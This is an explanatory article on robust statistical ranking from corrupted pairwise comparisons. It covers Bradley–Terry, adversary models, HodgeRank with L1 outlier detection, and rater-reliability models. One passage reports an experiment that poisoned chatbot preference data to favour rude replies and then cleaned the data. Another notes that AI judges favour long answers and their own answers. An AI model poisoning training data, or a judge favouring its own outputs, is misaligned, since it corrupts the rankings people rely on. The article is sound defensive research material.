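# Robust estimation from corrupted and adversarial pairwise comparisons

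## The Bradley–Terry model and the ways comparison data can be corrupted

Robust estimation from pairwise comparisons is a branch of statistics for ranking and scoring items from judgements of the form "A is better than B" when some of those judgements are careless, biased or forged. The items may be tennis players, videos, products or chatbots, and a rater is any person or program that compares them. Online shops and AI companies both use such data, and when a ranking is worth money, somebody has a reason to manipulate it.

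Raters are asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten mostly because marks are hard to pool. The numeric scores that individual users give are generally inconsistent, as Negahban, Oh and Shah point out in *Rank Centrality* (2012). Comparisons can also conflict. If one rater prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, no ranking agrees with all three. Estimating scores from such data requires a model of how often the better item is expected to lose.

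### The model and how analysts fit it

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). It gives every item i a positive weight w_i and sets

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

An item with twice the weight of another beats it two times in three. The algebra is easier with the score θ_i = log w_i, which can be any real number. The probability that item i beats item j is then σ(θ_i − θ_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. Only the gap between two scores matters, so adding the same number to every score changes no probabilities. Analysts therefore fix the scores by making them sum to zero or by setting one of them to zero. A gap of 0 is an even match, 0.405 means that the stronger item wins 60% of the time,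 and 2.94 means 95%.

AI companies use the same formula to train chatbots on human preferences. The items being compared are individual responses, and there are far too many to give each a separate score, so a fitted function called a reward model computes each response's score from its text.

Now the fitting. Suppose there are N comparisons. For comparison n, between items i and j, let y_n be 1 if i won and 0 if j won, and let p_n = σ(θ_i − θ_j) be the predicted probability that i wins. The log-likelihood of the scores is

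ℓ(θ) = Σ_n [ y_n log p_n + (1 − y_n) log(1 − p_n) ],

and the maximum likelihood estimate is the set of scores that makes this sum as large as possible. It is ordinary logistic regression in which the only input is who met whom.

The comparison graph has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that raters compared. If the graph splits into two disconnected pieces, scores in one piece can't be compared with scores in the other. Even in a connected graph, an item that has won every comparison gets an infinite score, because raising its score always raises the likelihood. L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that a unique finite estimate exists exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. A single false result can therefore determine whether an estimate exists. For example, an item that has beaten its only opponent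 in all 20 comparisons has no finite score, but if one of the 20 labels is reversed, the fitted difference between their scores is log 19, or 2.94.

The model also restricts which win probabilities can occur together. Ten items form 45 pairs, and Bradley–Terry derives all 45 win probabilities from nine free numbers. It can't represent rock, paper, scissors, because no set of scores puts rock above scissors, scissors above paper and paper above rock. Data of that kind will look corrupted to anyone who trusts the model, even if every rater was honest. But the restriction also helps detect real corruption. Under the model, the win probabilities behind honest comparisons must be consistent across the whole comparison graph. False comparisons often break that consistency, and many robust methods work by looking for where it fails.

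### The pull of one comparison

A comparison n between items i and j contributes y_n − p_n, the actual result minus the predicted one, to the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ_i, and the same amount with the opposite sign to the derivative with respect to θ_j. This contribution is the comparison's pull on the fit. At the maximum, the pulls on each item sum to zero, so every item's actual number of wins equals the number the fitted model predicts.

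For each comparison, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the winner's score is one minus the predicted probability of the result. This gradient is 0.05 when a favourite with a predicted probability of 0.95 wins, 0.5 in an even match, and 0.95 when the underdog wins. Maximum likelihood therefore gives the most weight to the most surprising results, which are the ones a forger must produce to lift a weak item.

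No comparison's pull on the estimate can exceed 1, whereas one wild measurement can move an ordinary average by any amount. But a bounded pull can still move the estimate a long way if the log-likelihood has little curvature. Each comparison adds p(1 − p) to that curvature. Suppose two items have met 100 times. If the record is 50–50, the curvature is 25, and one more result moves the fitted gap by about 0.5/25 = 0.02. If the record is 95–5, the curvature is only 4.75, and one more upset moves the gap by about 0.95/4.75 = 0.20 (refitting from scratch gives 0.18). The upset's pull is less than twice as strong as that of a result between equals, but it moves the gap about nine times as far.

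The shortcut is a simple case of influence, the first-order change in an estimate when one comparison gets slightly more or less weight. With many items, multiplying by the inverse of a curvature matrix replaces the division. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses influence to rank the votes on a leaderboard by how much each one matters, and treats reversing a vote as deleting the real result and adding its opposite. If i really won, deletion removes a pull of 1 − p on i's score and the false result adds a pull of −p, so a reversal lowers the total pull by exactly 1 for any pair. Reversing an expected win therefore affects the estimate much more than deleting it, which changes almost nothing.

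### Rank Centrality

The main alternative to maximum likelihood is spectral ranking, which computes the scores from a random walk on the comparison graph. In Rank Centrality, proposed by Negahban and colleagues, a walker at item i picks each neighbour j with probability 1/d_max, where d_max is the largest number of opponents that any item has. It then moves to j with probability equal to the share of their comparisons that j won, and otherwise stays at i. The walk therefore drifts towards winners, and an item gains more from beating strong opponents than weak ones. With unlimited uncorrupted data, the share of time the walker spends at each item is exactly proportional to the item's weight, because the traffic from i to j, which is proportional to w_i × w_j/(w_i + w_j), equals the traffic from j to i. For two items with a record of 60 to 40, the walker spends 60% of the time at the winner,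 which gives the same ratio of weights, 1.5, as maximum likelihood. In simulations with many items, the two methods had nearly the same error. For n items that each meet about d randomly chosen opponents k times, Negahban and colleagues proved that the relative error shrinks at least as fast as √(log n/(kd)), up to a constant that depends on how far apart the weights are. The proof assumes that every comparison came from the Bradley–Terry model.

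### What an adversary may change

A corrupted comparison is one that the true weights did not generate. Upsets can occur without corruption, because under the Bradley–Terry model the weaker item sometimes wins, and it wins often when the scores are close. In one experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the model favored the item with the lower true score. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels still held, with a slightly looser fit.

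To prove anything about corruption, a theorist must specify what the adversary can change, how much of it, and what the adversary knows beforehand. As a technical term, "adversary" covers a bored crowd worker as well as a competitor with a botnet. A guarantee against the worst adversary also holds against milder ones with the same budget.

The mildest form of corruption changes only the labels. Under random flips, each label is reversed independently with a fixed probability, regardless of content. Real mistakes are rarely so evenly spread, so *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also simulates flips that depend on the features of the responses and flips of clear-cut comparisons. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) instead add an arbitrary constant δ_n to the score gap of comparison n, so that i wins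 with probability σ(θ_i − θ_j + δ_n), and assume that δ_n is zero for all but a few comparisons. A shift of −3 applied to a gap of 0.405 turns a 60% favourite into an item that wins about 7% of the time. Bukharin and colleagues regard these sparse shifts as generally harder to deal with than random flips because an adversary can choose them deliberately and make them as harmful as it likes.

A stronger adversary can change which pairs appear in the data. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) lets the adversary add edges to the comparison graph, delete them, or replace the win rates on them. This model treats the data on each edge as either clean or worthless, which fits cases where someone has corrupted all the data on a pair but is poorly suited to cases where honest and dishonest people vote on the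 same pairs.

For that case it makes more sense to model the raters as corrupted. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) divides K raters into honest ones, who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and F Byzantine ones, who may answer however they like. The name comes from research on computer networks in which some machines fail in arbitrary ways. The Byzantine raters may be directed by one coordinator who knows the true weights, the honest votes, the comparison graph and the algorithm. They need hardly any of this knowledge to defeat Rank Centrality. If a constant fraction of raters is Byzantine and they vote for the weaker item in every pair, the relative error for some sets of weights stays above a fixed level, however many items and votes there are.

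Finally, an adversary can manipulate which items are compared without altering any result. In *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) start from a random graph in which each pair of items is equally likely to be compared, and let an adversary who sees the graph add any edges. Raters then compare all these pairs truthfully. The added comparisons give the analyst more information, but they destroy the even spread of the random graph, on which the sharpest known guarantees for maximum likelihood depend. Yang and colleagues restore nearly the same guarantee by weighting the comparisons unequally in the likelihood.

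### How much of it

The simplest corruption budget is ε, the fraction of all comparisons that may be false. It does not limit where the false comparisons fall. Suppose each of 100 items is compared with 50 others, giving 2,500 edges in the comparison graph. An ε of 2% allows 50 bad edges, enough to corrupt every edge of one chosen item. The other 99 items may still be ranked well, but the chosen item may land anywhere. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also use a per-item corruption rate γ, the largest share of any one item's edges that may be bad. With γ at 2% here, each item has at most one bad edge. For random comparison graphs, they found a sharp limit at γ = 1/4, beyond which even perfect knowledge of the honest win rates does not determine the weights.

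Other budgets count raters, as with F out of K, or count bad comparisons. Counting is natural in online learning, where a program picks a pair, sees the result and picks the next. *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) defines the total corruption C for this setting. In each round, nature draws a result for every possible pair. The adversary sees these results and the program's past choices, then reverses some of the results before the program chooses its pair. C is the sum of the changes over all rounds, including changes to pairs the program didn't choose, and the program doesn't know its value.

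If the number of corrupted comparisons is fixed, rather than the fraction, their share of the data shrinks as more comparisons are collected. Ten bad comparisons are 10% of 100 but only 0.1% of 10,000. Results for sparse shifts and for online learning often guarantee full recovery in the long run, which is possible because they assume the corrupted share shrinks.

### What the adversary knows

Random flips don't require an adversary with any knowledge. The next stronger model is Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Each data point comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and, with probability ε, from another distribution that the adversary chooses. The adversary may fully know the true weights and the algorithm, but must choose this distribution before seeing any data and cannot pick particular honest results to erase. The number of bad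 points is random. It averages εN, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes, but can exceed this.

Strong contamination removes these limits. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines it as an adversary who inspects the finished sample, then replaces up to εN points with arbitrary ones. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) describes an intermediate case, the oblivious adversary, who must choose which positions to corrupt and what values to put there before seeing the data, but can coordinate those values. Huber's adversary can't coordinate them, because the false points are drawn independently.

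Papers use these names inconsistently, so the definition is a safer guide than the name. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) say they use "the standard Huber contamination model", but they define an attacker who inspects the dataset and arbitrarily modifies up to εN of its entries, which is strong contamination. Their guarantees therefore hold against a more dangerous adversary than the label suggests. It would be worse to make the opposite mistake and assume, based on this paper, that a method limited to Huber contamination also protects against tampering after the data are collected. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes an adaptive variant of Huber's model, in which the adversary sees the data but can only add to it.

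*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves, for independent samples and a wide range of corruption types, that a task which is feasible against an adversary who can't see the sample is also feasible against one who can, given polynomially more data. But an analyst usually has one dataset of a fixed size and a standard method to run on it, and then whether the adversary can see the sample makes a large difference, as a small example shows.

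### Sixty wins to forty

A has won 60 of 100 comparisons with B, so the fitted score gap is log(60/40) ≈ 0.405. Suppose this is also the true gap, and 10% of the comparisons are then corrupted.

With random flips, A keeps 90% of its wins and gains 10% of B's, so its expected total is 54 + 4 = 58. The gap at that total is log(58/42), about 0.32. A is still ahead, but its lead has shrunk by a fifth.

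Under Huber contamination, the worst the adversary can do is make every contaminated comparison a win for B. On average, 10 of the 100 comparisons are contaminated, and A wins 54 of the 90 honest ones. B then has 46 wins in total, so the gap is log(54/46), or 0.16.

Under strong contamination, the adversary sees the results and reverses ten that A won. This makes the record 50–50 and reduces the gap to zero. Reversing an eleventh would put B ahead. The influence shortcut gives nearly the same change in the gap. The curvature is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 and each reversal shifts the pull by 1, so ten reversals should move the gap by 10/24 ≈ 0.417, compared with a true change of 0.405.

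| Corruption of 10% | A's expected wins in 100 | Gap at that record | Rate at which A's lead disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0.405 | n/a |
| Random flips | 58 | 0.32 | 50% |
| Huber contamination, all bad points favour B | 54 | 0.16 | 16.7% |
| Strong contamination, ten of A's wins reversed | 50 | 0 | 10% |

The effect of corruption also depends on what the adversary can do to the comparisons. Deleting ten of A's wins leaves a record of 50 to 40 and a gap of 0.22, while adding ten wins for B leaves 60 to 50 and a gap of 0.18. Doing both has the same effect as reversing ten of A's wins.

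Random flips preserve the order of two items, but they can reorder items that have faced different opponents because they shrink large score gaps by a greater percentage than small ones. At a 10% flip rate, the gap for a 95% favourite falls from 2.94 to 1.82, a loss of 38%, while the gap for a 60% favourite falls by 20%. For example, suppose A beats C 95% of the time, B beats D 80% of the time, D beats C 80% of the time, and raters never compared any other pair. The true scores put A 2.94 above C and B 2.77 above C, so A is better than B. With unlimited data and random flips at a 10% rate as the only corruption, the fitted scores put A 1.82 above C and B 2.09 above C, which wrongly ranks B first.

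### Why more data does not help

Collecting more comparisons reduces sampling noise but does not remove the bias caused by random flips. With a 60% favourite and honest comparisons, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 0.20 for 100 comparisons and about 0.02 for 10,000. Randomly flipping 10% of the results leaves the standard errors nearly unchanged but moves the value around which the estimates settle from 0.405 to 0.32. With 100 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.07 to 0.72 and includes the true gap. With 10,000, it runs from about 0.28 to 0.36 and excludes the true gap.

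Random flips can be corrected if the flip rate ε is known. If A wins a share q of the reported comparisons, its share before the flips was (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), so q = 0.58 and ε = 0.1 give 0.60. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a corrected training loss for chatbots with the same denominator. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because every label is a coin toss. The flip rate can't be estimated from this one pair, however much data there is. A reported share of 0.58 fits a 60% favourite with 10% of the labels flipped and a 90% favourite with 40% flipped equally well. Other pairs can help, because at a flip rate of 10% no item, however dominant, wins more than 90% of its reported comparisons. The most lopsided pairs in a large dataset therefore put a ceiling on the rate.

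Even when ε is known, a deliberate adversary can make it impossible to recover the truth. Diakonikolas and Kane give the argument for estimating the mean of normally distributed data. The adversary can choose bad points so that two different true means produce the same distribution of data, and then no amount of data can distinguish them. The argument applies to comparisons with little change. Suppose that A wins 54% of an unlimited number of reported comparisons and that 10% of the comparisons are corrupted. A may have a true win rate of 60% and lose all the corrupted comparisons, or the two items may be equal and A may win 90% of the corrupted ones. Any true win rate between 48.9% and 60% is consistent with the data, so we can't even tell which item is better.

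The same thing appears in error bounds as a sum of two terms. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) studies the average left after discarding the largest and smallest values in a sample of size n. When the data have standard deviation σ and an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of them, the bound has a fluctuation term proportional to σ/√n and a contamination term proportional to σ√ε. Collecting more data shrinks only the fluctuation term, and no other estimator can improve on the contamination term by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions about the data.

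With only one pair of items, there are no other comparisons to check a false record against. In a larger comparison graph, A and B have also been compared with C, D and many others, so a false record between A and B can be checked against those results. Robust estimators rely on this. Trimmed likelihood, for example, fits the model to the comparisons that are most probable under it and excludes the rest. The adversary's best response is therefore to corrupt enough of the graph that the false results agree with each other.

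## Video-quality ratings: finding a few wrong comparisons with HodgeRank and an L1 penalty

Companies that compress and stream video need to know how much worse the result looks to viewers. They can show people two versions of a clip and ask which looks better. Running such tests over the internet is cheap, but nobody supervises the raters. In *Robust Statistical Ranking*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) describe a typical failure, in which a rater loses patience during a long session and starts answering at random. An older safeguard, the transitivity satisfaction rate, measures how many triples of clips are free of cycles, but it requires complete and balanced data, which crowdsourced studies rarely have. Xu and colleagues wanted a method that works on incomplete, unbalanced data and identifies individual wrong comparisons.

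### Scores and cycles

They started from HodgeRank, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced as a way to fit scores by least squares. Let Y_n be the margin in comparison n between items i and j. It might be +1 if the rater prefers i and −1 if the rater prefers j, or a points difference in sport. HodgeRank chooses the scores that minimise

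Σ_n (Y_n − (θ_i − θ_j))².

Computing the solution means solving a system of linear equations, which is fast even on large comparison graphs. If the margins are the log-odds of win rates, the scores estimate Bradley–Terry scores. If the margins are ±1 votes, the scores are on a different scale, where a gap of 0.4 predicts that 70% of raters prefer the higher-scoring item.

The fit splits the data into fitted gaps θ_i − θ_j, which add up to zero around any loop of items, and residuals, which form cycles that no set of scores can explain. If A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and C beats A by 1, the least-squares scores are all equal and the data are entirely cyclic. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the data. Jiang and colleagues also separate cycles that show up in triangles from those that appear only in longer loops, which can occur when raters have skipped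 many pairs.

If the cyclic part is large, the data may not support a ranking, and *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (2026) develops this idea into a significance test. HodgeRank is still in use. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes it among its methods for ranking language models, and *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses it as a baseline for turning an AI judge's comparisons into training rewards.

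### What one wrong comparison looks like

Suppose raters have compared every pair of n items once and all the margins fit some set of scores perfectly. Now add an error e to the margin of A over B. Each item's least-squares score is the sum of its margins divided by n, so A's score rises by e/n, B's falls by e/n, and the fitted gap between them grows by 2e/n. This leaves a residual of e(1 − 2/n) on the wrong comparison. Every other comparison involving A or B gets a residual of size e/n, and the rest get none.

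With three items, all three residuals have size e/3. For example, suppose A should beat B by 1, B should beat C by 1 and A should beat C by 2, but the record has C beating A by 1. This gives the perfect cycle described above, and it is impossible to tell from the data which of the three comparisons is wrong. With four items, the bad edge has a residual of e/2, twice the e/4 of its neighbours. In general, the ratio is n − 2, which is 14 for the 16 items in each group of the video study.

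The scores absorb a larger share of a comparison's error when the graph is sparse. If a comparison is the only link between two parts of the graph, the scores absorb all of its error. Its residual is then zero however large the error is, so no method based on residuals can detect it.

### One error term per comparison

Even where a bad edge stands out, *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (2025) points out that HodgeRank's residuals need a threshold before they count as conflicts. The method of Xu and colleagues supplies one. They assume that

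Y_n = θ_i − θ_j + δ_n + noise,

where δ_n is the error in comparison n and is zero for most comparisons. They then choose the scores and the errors together to minimise

Σ_n [ ½(Y_n − (θ_i − θ_j) − δ_n)² + λ|δ_n| ].

Without the last term, the δ's could make any set of scores fit the data exactly, so the scores would be arbitrary. The last term is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the errors δ, and it sets most of them to exactly zero. Least squares with this penalty is called the LASSO, and Xu and colleagues call their version Huber-LASSO.

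The name comes from an equivalence with the loss function that Peter Huber proposed for robust regression. With the scores fixed, let r be the residual of one comparison before any correction. The best δ minimises ½(r − δ)² + λ|δ|. If |r| is at most λ, the best δ is 0 and the minimum is r²/2. If |r| is larger, the best δ leaves a residual of size λ, and the minimum is λ²/2 + λ(|r| − λ) = λ|r| − λ²/2. This minimum, quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, is Huber's loss. Adding a penalised error term to every comparison therefore gives the same scores as fitting with Huber's loss, but it also lists the comparisons that may be wrong.

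The L1 penalty also has the weaknesses of Huber's method. In *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010), She and Owen prove a version of the equivalence that also estimates the noise level. They warn that Huber's method works poorly with data points that strongly influence the fit, such as the only link between two parts of a graph. It can also miss outliers that mask one another, or flag good points by mistake.

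λ is hard to choose. The usual method, cross-validation, tests the fit on held-out data, but when a comparison is held out, the remaining data contain no information about its δ. Xu and colleagues found this highly unstable. They suggest a variant that holds out random mixtures of comparisons, but it can fail when the errors are numerous and small. As a fallback, they start with a very large λ, lower it gradually and record the order in which comparisons acquire a nonzero δ. The analyst can then discard the first 5%, for example.

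Later work has used the same error terms in other models. Bukharin and colleagues, for example, include sparse shifts in a Bradley–Terry likelihood for reward models. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) attaches a group of error terms to each ranking a user gives and penalises the group as a whole.

### The bias of the L1 estimate

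An L1 penalty never removes an error completely, because the correction stops when the residual has shrunk to λ. With 16 items, one error of e = 2 and λ = 0.2, ordinary least squares gets the gap between A and B wrong by 2e/n = 0.25, and Huber-LASSO reduces this to about 0.03. The simplest fix is to delete the flagged comparisons and run least squares on the rest.

Linearized Bregman Iteration removes the bias in a single run. It keeps a running total for each comparison and, at every small time step, adds the comparison's current residual to it. While the total is between −1 and 1, δ_n stays at zero. Once the total leaves that range, δ_n grows quickly until it has absorbed the whole residual, and the total stops changing. In the 16-item example, the bad comparison has a residual of 1.75, and its total leaves the range at time 0.57. Its neighbours' totals have only reached 0.07 by then, and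 they stop there because correcting the bad comparison removes their residuals as well. With noisy data every total would eventually leave the range, so the analyst must stop early, and the stopping time plays the role of 1/λ.

In *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (quality of experience), Xu, Yan and colleagues (2017) replace the L1 penalty with a limit of K errors. One of their algorithms fits the scores, sets aside the K comparisons with the largest residuals, refits to the rest, and repeats until the selection stops changing. It always terminates, but it may not find the best selection, which is NP-hard to find in the worst case. On 100 simulated datasets of 2,000 comparisons each, with 20% reversed, it took 0.6 seconds in total, while the LASSO took 35 seconds.

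Since K is usually unknown, they also give an adaptive version for ±1 votes. It counts the votes that contradict the current ranking, removes three-quarters as many votes, starting with the worst, and refits. It then raises the number removed by 3% each round until that number matches the number of contradictions. The adaptive version took 4.9 seconds on the same task.

### When it finds the right comparisons

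Xu and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, Huber-LASSO and Linearized Bregman Iteration each identify exactly the bad comparisons with high probability. One condition is that no combination of the errors can be fully explained by changing the scores. Another is that the cyclic pattern an error on an honest comparison would leave must not look too much like a combination of the patterns from the bad comparisons. If this second condition fails, Huber-LASSO flags at least one honest comparison more than half the time. The second condition is easy to meet when the analyst picks pairs at random and the graph is large.

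The third condition, that the errors be large, is demanding. Each δ_n appears in only one comparison, so collecting more comparisons doesn't make it easier to measure. The theorem for Linearized Bregman Iteration needs errors of at least 4σ√(log m), where σ is the standard deviation of the honest noise and m is the number of comparisons. For m = 3,840, the size of one group in the video study, that is over 11σ. Reversing a ±1 vote creates an error of 2, which is only 2σ for a pair on which honest raters split evenly, since σ is then 1. The guarantee therefore applies to measured margins with small noise, and to yes-or-no votes only where honest raters are almost unanimous.

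The 2017 theorem, which covers an algorithm closely related to the fixed-K one, holds only when there are few errors. It requires that fitted scores account for less than half the sum of squares of any error pattern confined to 3K comparisons. With ten items and one comparison per pair, this condition allows one error in 45 comparisons. For a group in the video study, with 16 clips and 32 votes per pair, it allows at most 74 errors in 3,840 votes, or 1.9%, even if the honest votes contain no noise.

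### Simulations

In practice the methods tolerate far more than this. Xu and colleagues simulated 16 items with a known order, drew random pairs and reversed some of the results at random. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reversed comparison ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unreversed one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

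| Share reversed | AUC with 1,000 comparisons | AUC with 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 20% | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 30% | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 0.903 | 0.984 |
| 45% | 0.782 | 0.933 |
| 50% | 0.503 | 0.501 |

These figures are for the LASSO, and Linearized Bregman Iteration came within 0.02 of them at every rate below 50%. But the simulated honest raters never make a mistake, so every result that contradicts the true order is a planted error, and a method that gets the order right has also found all the errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest raters would sometimes choose the lower-ranked item too, and no method could tell their votes from planted votes for the same item.

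A second simulation is closer to the theory, because its margins are measurements with small noise. Xu and colleagues reconstructed a picture of 29,322 pixels from 346,737 differences in brightness between nearby pixels, with large errors in 10% of them. Linearized Bregman Iteration had a mean squared error of 0.17%, compared with 1.66% for least squares. None of the LASSO packages they used could handle a problem of that size.

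### Real videos, images and basketball games

The video dataset, PC-VQA, has 38,400 votes from 209 raters. It covers ten reference videos, each grouped with 15 distorted versions, and every pair within a group received 32 votes. In the group that Xu and colleagues examined, the 5% of votes that looked most suspicious all favoured the lower-scoring clip of the pair. Removing them swapped clips 3 and 12, which least squares had placed tenth and eleventh. The new order agrees with the direct vote, in which 21 of 32 raters preferred clip 12.

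PC-IQA is an incomplete dataset of 23,097 votes on 240 images from 186 raters. Seven of the 11 people who compared images 2 and 10 directly preferred image 10. After removing 5% of the votes, both of the less biased methods still ranked image 2 higher because of comparisons with other images. Xu and colleagues then asked 20 more people to judge the pair carefully in a laboratory, and 80% chose image 2. This is good evidence that indirect comparisons can correct a small direct vote, although it comes from a single pair. The seven raters may not have been careless, because image 2 is blurred and image 10 has blocky artefacts in the background, so the choice depends on where a person looks.

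A result flagged as an outlier may be surprising but correct. Xu and colleagues applied their methods to the point margins of all 1,230 regular-season NBA games of 2010–11 and listed 13 outliers. Four of these are heavy defeats of the Atlanta Hawks, including a 100–59 loss at home. Dropping the outliers lifts the Hawks from 18th to 15th and from 1.1 points below average to 0.65 above. But the scores were correct, and losing by 41 points is arguably evidence that a team is weaker.

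The 2017 adaptive algorithm flags many more votes. In one PC-VQA group it flagged 716 of the 3,840 votes, nearly a fifth. According to the published vote counts, exactly 716 votes contradict its final ranking, so it removed every vote that disagreed. The order barely changes, but the scores lose most of their information about how close the clips are, because the remaining votes on each pair are unanimous. Four clips that lay within 0.12 of each other under least squares are spread over 0.30 afterwards. Removing honest votes for the lower-ranked clip therefore corrupts the data if the aim is to estimate Bradley–Terry scores rather than just an order.

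### Splitting a matrix instead

Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024), in *CURATRON*, instead look for sparse errors in the n × n matrix of log-odds for every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model each entry is θ_i − θ_j, so the matrix has rank 2, meaning every row is a combination of the same two rows. Scattered errors raise the rank. Their algorithm RORATRON uses robust principal component analysis, a standard technique, to split the matrix into a rank-2 part and a part with few nonzero entries. It then ranks the items by how many opponents each one beats in the rank-2 part. A second algorithm, also called CURATRON, handles incomplete data by estimating the missing entries first.

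Nguyen and colleagues prove that RORATRON works when each item has fewer than n/(1024μ²) corrupted pairs, where μ is at least 1 and grows when a few items have extreme scores. The number of errors tolerated per item is proportional to n, as they say, but the per-item corruption rate must be below 0.1%, compared with the limit of 25% that Agarwal and colleagues found for random comparison graphs. With 1,024 items or fewer, the guarantee allows no corruption.

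The experiments again go well beyond the theorem. With 500 items and about 100 corrupted pairs per item, RORATRON had a lower error than maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality, though the planted errors were huge and pointed in random directions. Nguyen and colleagues also inserted five rude, unhelpful replies into the data for each of 80 prompts and rigged the comparisons to favour those replies. A language model trained on the rigged preferences won 0% of its comparisons with a GPT-4 model, while one trained on the original data won 8.2%. A model trained on the rigged data after RORATRON had cleaned it, with the help of some made-up replies marked as bad, won 10.8%.

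### Errors that agree with each other

In that test, the adversary boosted each rude reply against only 45% of the genuine ones. If it had raised the reply's log-odds by the same amount against all of them, the matrix would still have had rank 2 and HodgeRank would have found no new cycles. Both approaches depend on errors being few and unrelated, and coordinated raters can break that condition whenever they choose.

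Errors can be coordinated even when nobody colludes. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges are sensitive to the order in which they see two answers, and that they favour long answers and their own answers. If a judge adds a bonus to each answer in proportion to its length, the error in each comparison is the difference between two bonuses, which has the same form as a difference between two scores. This error affects nearly every comparison, creates no cycles and directly biases the ranking.

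## Crowd workers who guess, answer backwards or collude

Huber-LASSO gives every comparison its own error term, but crowdsourced errors often come from a simpler source, the habits of individual workers. Some workers click without reading so they can get paid quickly. Others misunderstand the task and pick the easier text when asked for the harder one. Such workers repeat the same kind of mistake, so each extra answer from one of them gives more evidence of how far to trust that worker's other answers.

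### A reliability for each rater

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added one number per rater to the Bradley–Terry model. In their version, Crowd-BT, rater k has a reliability η_k, the probability of reporting the true preference rather than its opposite. If p = σ(θ_i − θ_j) is the usual probability that i beats j, then

P(rater k prefers i to j) = η_k p + (1 − η_k)(1 − p).

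At η_k = 1 this is the ordinary model. At η_k = ½ the probability is ½ whatever the scores are, so a guesser's answers drop out of the likelihood. Below ½ the answers become useful again, because a vote for i is evidence for j. When one item is an 80% favourite, a rater with reliability 0.9 picks it 74% of the time and a rater with reliability 0.1 picks it 26% of the time, and the two are equally informative. Near an even match, an answer carries (2η_k − 1)² times as much information as a perfect rater's, which is 64% for both of them.

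The reliability also reduces the effect of surprising answers. In the ordinary model, an upset with a predicted probability of 0.05 has a pull of 0.95. If the answer comes from a rater with η_k = 0.9, its pull is only 0.27, which is less than the 0.4 of an even match, because there is a 68% chance that the rater slipped.

Chen and colleagues fit the model by alternating between the scores and the reliabilities, holding one fixed while they improve the other. To keep every score finite, they add an imaginary item that each real item beats once and loses to once. A harder problem is that the likelihood has two mirror-image peaks. Reversing the sign of every score and replacing every η_k with 1 − η_k leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't determine which end of the ranking is the top. To choose a peak, they either start the search from the assumption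 that every rater is perfect or first test each rater on a few "gold" pairs with known answers.

In the simulation, 100 raters gave a total of 4,000 answers about 100 items. The table shows the share of item pairs each method ordered correctly.

| Average reliability | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from perfect raters | Crowd-BT, starting from five gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
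| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

At an average reliability of 0.33, the default start led the search to the wrong peak, which ordered nearly nine in ten pairs backwards. Five gold pairs per rater were enough to fix this. The good result at 0.50 probably involved some luck, because the search begins with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit that happened to favour the true order slightly. With another sample, the fit could have favoured the reverse order.

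Crowd-BT needs many answers from each rater but not about each pair. In another simulation, with 4,000 answers in total, it ordered 95.5% of item pairs correctly when 4,000 pairs got one answer each, and 79.3% when 200 pairs got 20 answers each.

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on real judgements of reading difficulty. They took 491 documents with known difficulty levels from 1 to 12 and asked 624 people on CrowdFlower which of two passages was harder to read. Each person could give at most 40 answers, and together they gave 12,728, or about 20 each. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, Bradley–Terry 68.2%, and taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting gave 66.9%. The gain from modelling the raters was small because most of them were good, and about half were perfect by Crowd-BT's estimate.

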